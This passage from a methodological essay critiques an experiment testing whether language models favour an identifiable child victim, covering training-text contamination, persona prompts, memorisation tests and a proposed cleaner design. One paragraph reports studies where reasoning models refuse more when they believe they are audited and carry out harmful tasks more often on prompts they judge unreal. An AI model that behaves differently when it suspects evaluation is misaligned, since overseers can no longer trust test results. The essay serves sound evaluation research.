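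A cheaper version could use models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. Running the same matched stories on every copy would show whether the gap is there from the start or first appears during instruction training or preference training. This would show which stage is worth an expensive experiment, though not which texts or raters were responsible.

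## Whether models recognise the test or imitate a human participant

Language models learn from psychology papers as well as charity appeals. Rokia's story and the amounts people gave after reading it have been in print for nearly two decades. *Vignette contamination* is the presence of a test story, or reports of its results, in a model's training text. A contaminated model might give Rokia more because it has learned how subjects in this experiment usually behave.

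### Four reasons not to take a gift at face value

A model may have memorised a story well enough to continue it word for word. That alone would not make it favour either appeal, but a model that has also memorised the results might repeat the published amounts. The models Raiyan tested did not repeat them. People gave the famine victims $1.17 on average, while every model's average was at least $2.25.

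A model may also have learned the published finding without memorising the story. It could reproduce the finding by giving more to the child, or treat it as a bias to correct and give her the same or less. GPT-5.2 gave the child less on average. This might be overcorrection, but a model that rated the famine as the greater need would also give her less.

A model may recognise that a prompt is a test even if the story is new to it. It might then give the answer that a grader seems likely to approve of, such as a generous gift or an equal one. It might also treat the money as imaginary and give it all away.

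Finally, a model may imitate a human participant and give what it predicts a person would give. It would predict a large gap between donations for Rokia and for the famine if it relied on older textbooks, but almost no gap if it gave more weight to recent replications.

### How familiar the main experiment is

Raiyan's prompts allow for all four possibilities. One version of each appeal uses the published text almost unchanged, and the other children's stories follow Rokia's template. One of these children, Moussa, has the same name as the boy in the Swedish experiment on giving to one child or two. The prompts also copy the original payment, answer choices and questions about feelings.

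Models recognised the effect 94.5 percent of the time, but this is weaker evidence of contamination than it seems. Raiyan asked whether the model was aware of "the psychological phenomenon known as the 'identifiable victim effect'". Because the question names the effect, a model can answer yes without connecting the effect to Rokia. A better test would be to show the model her story and ask where it comes from.

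Raiyan is also unclear about when the models saw this question, describing it in one place as a separate probe and in another as an addition after the main response. If it was part of the donation prompt, even the models that were not taught about the bias read the effect's name before choosing a gift. Raiyan also asked whether awareness of the effect had influenced the gift, but does not report the answers.

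Every reply includes a short explanation of the gift, which researchers could easily search for mentions of the effect, an experiment or earlier donors. A mention would show that the model had made the connection, but the model could also make the connection without mentioning it.

### Answering as a person would

In each of the second to tenth experiments, Raiyan tells the model to answer "as a person would", so the results can't separate the model's own recommendation from its forecast of human behaviour. Raiyan also asks for the model's "genuine reactions" in the same instruction, but a model can follow it by describing how people usually react.

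Wang and colleagues advise researchers not to assign a persona unless the research question requires one. They report that models with a persona tend to answer like outsiders describing a group rather than like its members. In their own experiments, personas such as an occupation changed models' preferences but not how consistently the models pursued them.

Some personas make little difference. In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Borin and colleagues (2025) gave models names that suggested different genders and ethnic groups, then had them fill in a questionnaire about seeking gains and avoiding losses. The names did not significantly change the scores, but unlike Raiyan's instruction, a name does not tell a model how to behave.

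The prompts without a persona in Raiyan's basic experiment could show whether the gap appears without the participant role, but Raiyan does not report their results separately. If the headline figures come from these prompts, as seemed plausible earlier, the gap was 27 cents without the persona and about six cents with it. The role would then have narrowed the gap, whereas we would expect models acting out the textbook result to widen it.

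Even a full breakdown could not show how a model behaves when nothing suggests an experiment, because the prompts without a persona still describe the model as having just earned $5 for completing a survey. A chatbot does not earn money, so it has to imagine being someone who does. Raiyan's methods section also describes the model as an independent evaluator for a philanthropic organisation, but none of the published prompts assigns that role.

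Removing the persona may also change which replies the researcher can count. Wang and colleagues give examples of models declining to take a survey because they were AI systems. Raiyan discards replies without a readable amount, so refusals would be left out of the averages. If models refused one appeal more often than the other, leaving out those refusals could create a false gap between the average gifts or hide a real one.

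### Testing what a model remembers

The most direct test of memory is to give the model the opening of a story and see whether it can continue the text word for word. A long, exact continuation is strong evidence that the model has memorised the story. Failure is weaker evidence that the model doesn't know the story, because it may know the plot and the experiment's result but not the wording.

The lesson about bias in Raiyan's prompts dates Jessica McClure's fall into the well to 1989, though it happened in 1987. If the published lesson contains the same mistake, a model that fills in 1989 has probably learned the passage rather than the facts of the event.

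In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) ran several tests of whether 21 models had memorised four well-known questionnaires about personality and values. When they blanked out the most important word of a question, the models supplied it 39 percent of the time on average, and GPT-5 supplied it 79 percent of the time.

The models did worse when they had to reproduce a question given only the questionnaire's name and the question's number. Their versions had an average similarity of 0.31 to the real wording, about the same as a short definition of the trait the question measures (0.32). So the typical model had not memorised the questions in order, even if it knew what the questionnaire was about.

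Models matched questions to traits very well, with an average score of 0.94 out of 1. Han and colleagues count this as contamination, but a careful reader could often do the same without having seen the questionnaire, for example by guessing that a question about being reserved measures extraversion. Likewise, a model that reads about Rokia beside famine statistics may work out the experiment's purpose.

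Han and colleagues also asked models to answer so that they got a particular score. GPT-5 missed the target by an average of 0.10 points, while random answers would miss by about two points. This shows that the model can produce a result on request, but not whether it does so unasked. The equivalent test for donations would ask a model which gifts would make the identifiable victim effect look large. A model that could not answer would be unlikely to produce the effect deliberately.

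Qwen3 235B, one of the 21 models, supplied the missing word only 18 percent of the time, the lowest rate of all. In Raiyan's experiment, it still gave the named child 89 cents more than the famine victims. This weakly suggests that a model can favour the child without having memorised test materials well, though Qwen3 235B may have memorised Rokia's letter better than questionnaires.

*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) describes another way to detect memorised text, which assumes that models vary their answers less on text from their training data. This method would not work well on Raiyan's replies, because most models seem to have given nearly constant answers to all five versions of each appeal, including the less familiar ones.

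### Changing the words or the meaning

Another method changes the names, places and numbers in a story but keeps its structure. If the preference for Rokia disappears when the girl has another name and lives in another country, the model was probably responding to the familiar text. If the preference remains, the model may have a general preference for identifiable victims or may have learned the pattern of the experiment.

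According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), paraphrasing a test controls for word-for-word memory, but controlling for knowledge spread across many texts requires new material. The identifiable victim effect appears in many papers and textbooks, so changing Rokia's name may not stop a model from recognising the experiment. The same paper finds that web searches for exam questions badly underestimate how many a model has memorised, so a researcher can't conclude that a story is new to a model just because a search doesn't find it.

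A stronger test keeps the familiar words but reverses the right answer. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* applied this test to 30 moral scenarios. In one, a person cuts off a village elder's beard to shame him, and changing one letter turned "shame" into "shave". On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4, people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82.

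The researchers compared how 374 people and several models rated the original and reworded scenarios. A correlation near 1 between the two sets of ratings means that the changes in meaning hardly affected how the scenarios ranked.

| Raters | Correlation between original and reworded scenarios | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.42 |
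| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.83 | 1.25 |

Centaur is a version of Llama trained further on about ten million answers from 160 psychology experiments. The extra training made little difference here. After correction for multiple tests, neither Llama's correlation nor Centaur's differed reliably from the human one. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may interpret such sentences more accurately.

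A model can also fail this test without having memorised anything, because it may overlook a changed letter or assume that "shave" is a typing error. The researchers warned the models that strange wording was deliberate, but asking each model to explain what happened in the scenario would be a better check.

The reversed version of the Rokia appeal could state that another donor has already paid for all her care, that her family has no use for more money, and that a gift to the famine fund would feed a hungry child for a week. A model that still gave to Rokia would be responding to the appeal's familiar form rather than its content.

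### Unpublished results and training dates

Researchers can also run an experiment on people and give the same materials to a model before they publish anything, so the model can't have memorised the results. If it predicts them well, it has learned something general about how people respond, though possibly from reports of similar experiments. This is a better test of how well a model imitates people than of what it would recommend, because its answers are judged against the human results.

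Training dates offer a rougher check. A model's *training cut-off* is the date of the latest text in its training data, so a story written after that date should be new to it. This check can help only with later material, and can't rule out exposure to Rokia's story, which appeared in print long before any current model existed. Models trained after April 2026, for instance, may have been trained on Raiyan's paper, including the stories about Emily and her dog.

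Maier, Wong and Feldman published their failed replication of the identifiable-victim effect in 2023. A model with an earlier training cut-off could have learned only that the effect was well established, while a later one might also have learned that it is in doubt. If models imitate what the literature reports, the later ones should show a smaller gap when they play participants. But newer models differ from older ones in many other ways, so a smaller gap would only be suggestive.

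### When the prompt names the experiment

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) directly tested whether naming an experiment changes the result. It repeated five classic experiments, none of them on the identifiable victim effect. In each, the prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and used either the textbook version or invented content with the same structure.

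The table shows four of them for GPT-OSS-120B, one of the two models with the largest preference for the child in Raiyan's basic experiment. Conformity is the share of answers that follow a group that is plainly wrong about the length of a line. The framing effect is how much more often the model picks a sure outcome when the options describe gains than when they describe losses. Anchoring is how far an estimate moves toward an arbitrary number, where 1 means it moves all the way. The sunk cost effect is how much more often the model continues a failing project because money has already been spent on it.

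| Effect | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | New content, unnamed | New content, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0% | 83% | 0% | 39% | about 37% |
| Framing | 2 points | 62 points | 2 points | 79 points | about 50 points |
| Anchoring | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 | about 0.49 |
| Sunk cost | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points | about 35 points |

Naming the experiment produced conformity and framing effects that were otherwise almost absent. In some replies, the model stated which line was correct and then gave the group's wrong answer anyway. Naming the experiment did not produce a sunk cost effect, which is just as famous, so a model that knows a finding does not always act it out.

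The larger framing effect on new content shows that the model was not just repeating the textbook answer, but it may have learned the general rule that people in framing experiments prefer a sure gain to a gamble and a gamble to a sure loss. So testing a model with a new story about a hungry child can't by itself rule out knowledge of the identifiable victim effect.

Llama 3.3 70B seemed more to be repeating a textbook example. When the prompt named the conformity experiment and described the model as warm and cooperative, it followed the group in 46 percent of answers on the textbook task and 4 percent on the new one. Without that description, it almost never followed the group. However, the new task was harder for some models, and the description mentions group harmony, so the model may only have been following instructions.

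The study is also limited because Bose ran every experiment except conformity on a single model and used only one scenario in each version of the framing experiment. Still, the results suggest another reading of Raiyan's teaching experiment. If the model was playing a participant, the lesson could have prompted it to show the bias rather than avoid it.

Researchers could test this with prompts that falsely claim people give more to statistical victims than to named children. If the gap in the model's responses reversed, the model would be reproducing whatever result the prompt described. Bose suggests a similar test in which the prompt gives an experiment the wrong name, but has not run it.

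### Noticing an evaluation

A model may behave differently under evaluation even if it doesn't know which experiment it is in. Bose summarises two studies in which reasoning models refused more requests when they thought they were being audited and complied more when they thought the situation was hypothetical. Models carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often on prompts they recognised as unreal. These studies tested safety rather than charity, and they do not show whether awareness of being tested would raise or lower donations.

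Raiyan's prompts contain several clues that they are tests, including the survey, the rating scales and the strict answer format. Wang and colleagues warn that multiple-choice answers can also reveal an experiment's purpose or lead a model to recall its training text. A researcher could test whether the model can tell these prompts from ordinary donors' messages by showing both to a fresh copy of the model and asking whether each came from an experiment.

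To find out whether recognising the test affects the gift, the researcher would have to remove the clues one at a time and measure the gap after each removal. An easy first step is to ask for the gift in an ordinary sentence instead of a fixed form. If the gap stayed the same as the clues were removed, recognising the test would be an unlikely explanation for it.

### Familiarity in real use

Some familiar material may be worth keeping in a test. Charities write about single children much as the published letter describes Rokia, and a model sold to the public draws on everything it has learned when it answers a donor. If it recommends a larger donation for a child like Rokia, the donor gets that advice whether it comes from an old psychology paper, thousands of fundraising letters or something else.

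This is a good argument for predicting what a model will recommend for appeals of this kind. A charity that wants to know how a chatbot will treat its letters should test real ones and need not remove every familiar phrase. But the result may not carry over to hospital notes or a spreadsheet of grant applications, where nothing resembles Rokia's story. The result also doesn't show why the model prefers the child, which matters to a developer who wants to change its behaviour.

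The argument does not justify giving the model a participant's role or including signs of a test, because a donor's message would normally contain neither. If a model gives more to a named child only when it plays a research subject, its ordinary advice may not show this preference. If it treats victims equally only when it notices a test, the test will make its ordinary advice look more impartial than it is.

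Imitating a human participant is appropriate when researchers want to use models in place of people. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) scores simulated participants by whether they reproduce human findings that later, independent evidence supports. By that standard, a large preference for Rokia would count against a model, since large samples of people no longer show one.

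### A cleaner experiment

A better experiment would describe projects that each cure a stated number of children, and ask for the most that a foundation with $100 million should pay. The project would help either one child or 100, and would either name a child or not:

- "A six-year-old girl"
- "Sena, a six-year-old girl"
- "100 six-year-old girls"
- "Sena and 99 other six-year-old girls"

All four versions would have the same illness, treatment and certainty of a cure. Comparing the named and unnamed versions would measure the effect of the name, and comparing the versions with one child and 100 would measure sensitivity to the number helped.

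Each description would appear in three kinds of prompt. The first would tell the model to answer as a study participant would. The second would be an ordinary request for advice, and the third would be the same request with a sentence announcing a test. The model would judge some projects separately and others side by side. Each side-by-side pair would contain a named project and an unnamed one, and the pairs would cover every combination of one child and 100 children.

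This makes 24 prompts per story, half with one project and half with two. Running each prompt twice for 45 new stories about different patients and illnesses (the number suggested earlier for matched pairs) would produce 2,160 replies per model.

Researchers would put Rokia's letter into the same 24 prompts, changing only what is needed to set the name, the number helped and the benefit. If her story were no different from the new ones, it would have only a 1 in 46 chance of producing the largest gap. A larger gap might still mean only that her story is more moving. To check, researchers could rewrite it with the same facts but a new name, country and wording, and see whether the gap shrinks.

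The table gives the pattern that each explanation predicts. Here, the gap is the extra amount for a project that names a child.

| If the model | The results should show |
|---|---|
| Has memorised Rokia's story | A larger gap for her letter than for the rewritten version and the new stories |
| Reproduces the published finding | A gap for new stories too, which reverses after a false lesson |
| Corrects for the published finding | No gap, or a reversed one, when the contrast is obvious, but a gap when it is hard to notice |
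| Plays a human subject | A gap in participant prompts that shrinks in ordinary requests |
| Reacts to being tested | A different gap when the prompt announces a test |
| Favours named victims in general | A similar gap for old and new stories in every kind of prompt |
| Values the number helped but not names | No gap, but much more money for 100 children than for one |
| Can judge numbers only by comparison | Much more money for 100 children only when it sees the projects side by side |

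The false lesson and the test for correction would both need a small additional set of prompts. The test for correction needs them because a model that corrects for a bias behaves like a model without one as long as it recognises the situation. Researchers could hide the contrast by placing the child's name in the middle of a long project report, among budgets and staff lists.

More than one explanation may apply to the same model. For example, a model might favour named victims a little in ordinary requests and much more when it plays a human participant. Researchers should therefore report the size of each difference in dollars instead of choosing one explanation for each model.

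The stories would remain new only until someone published them. Researchers could release half with the results and keep the other half private for testing later models. If a later model's gap changed on the published half but not on the private half, contamination would be the likely reason.
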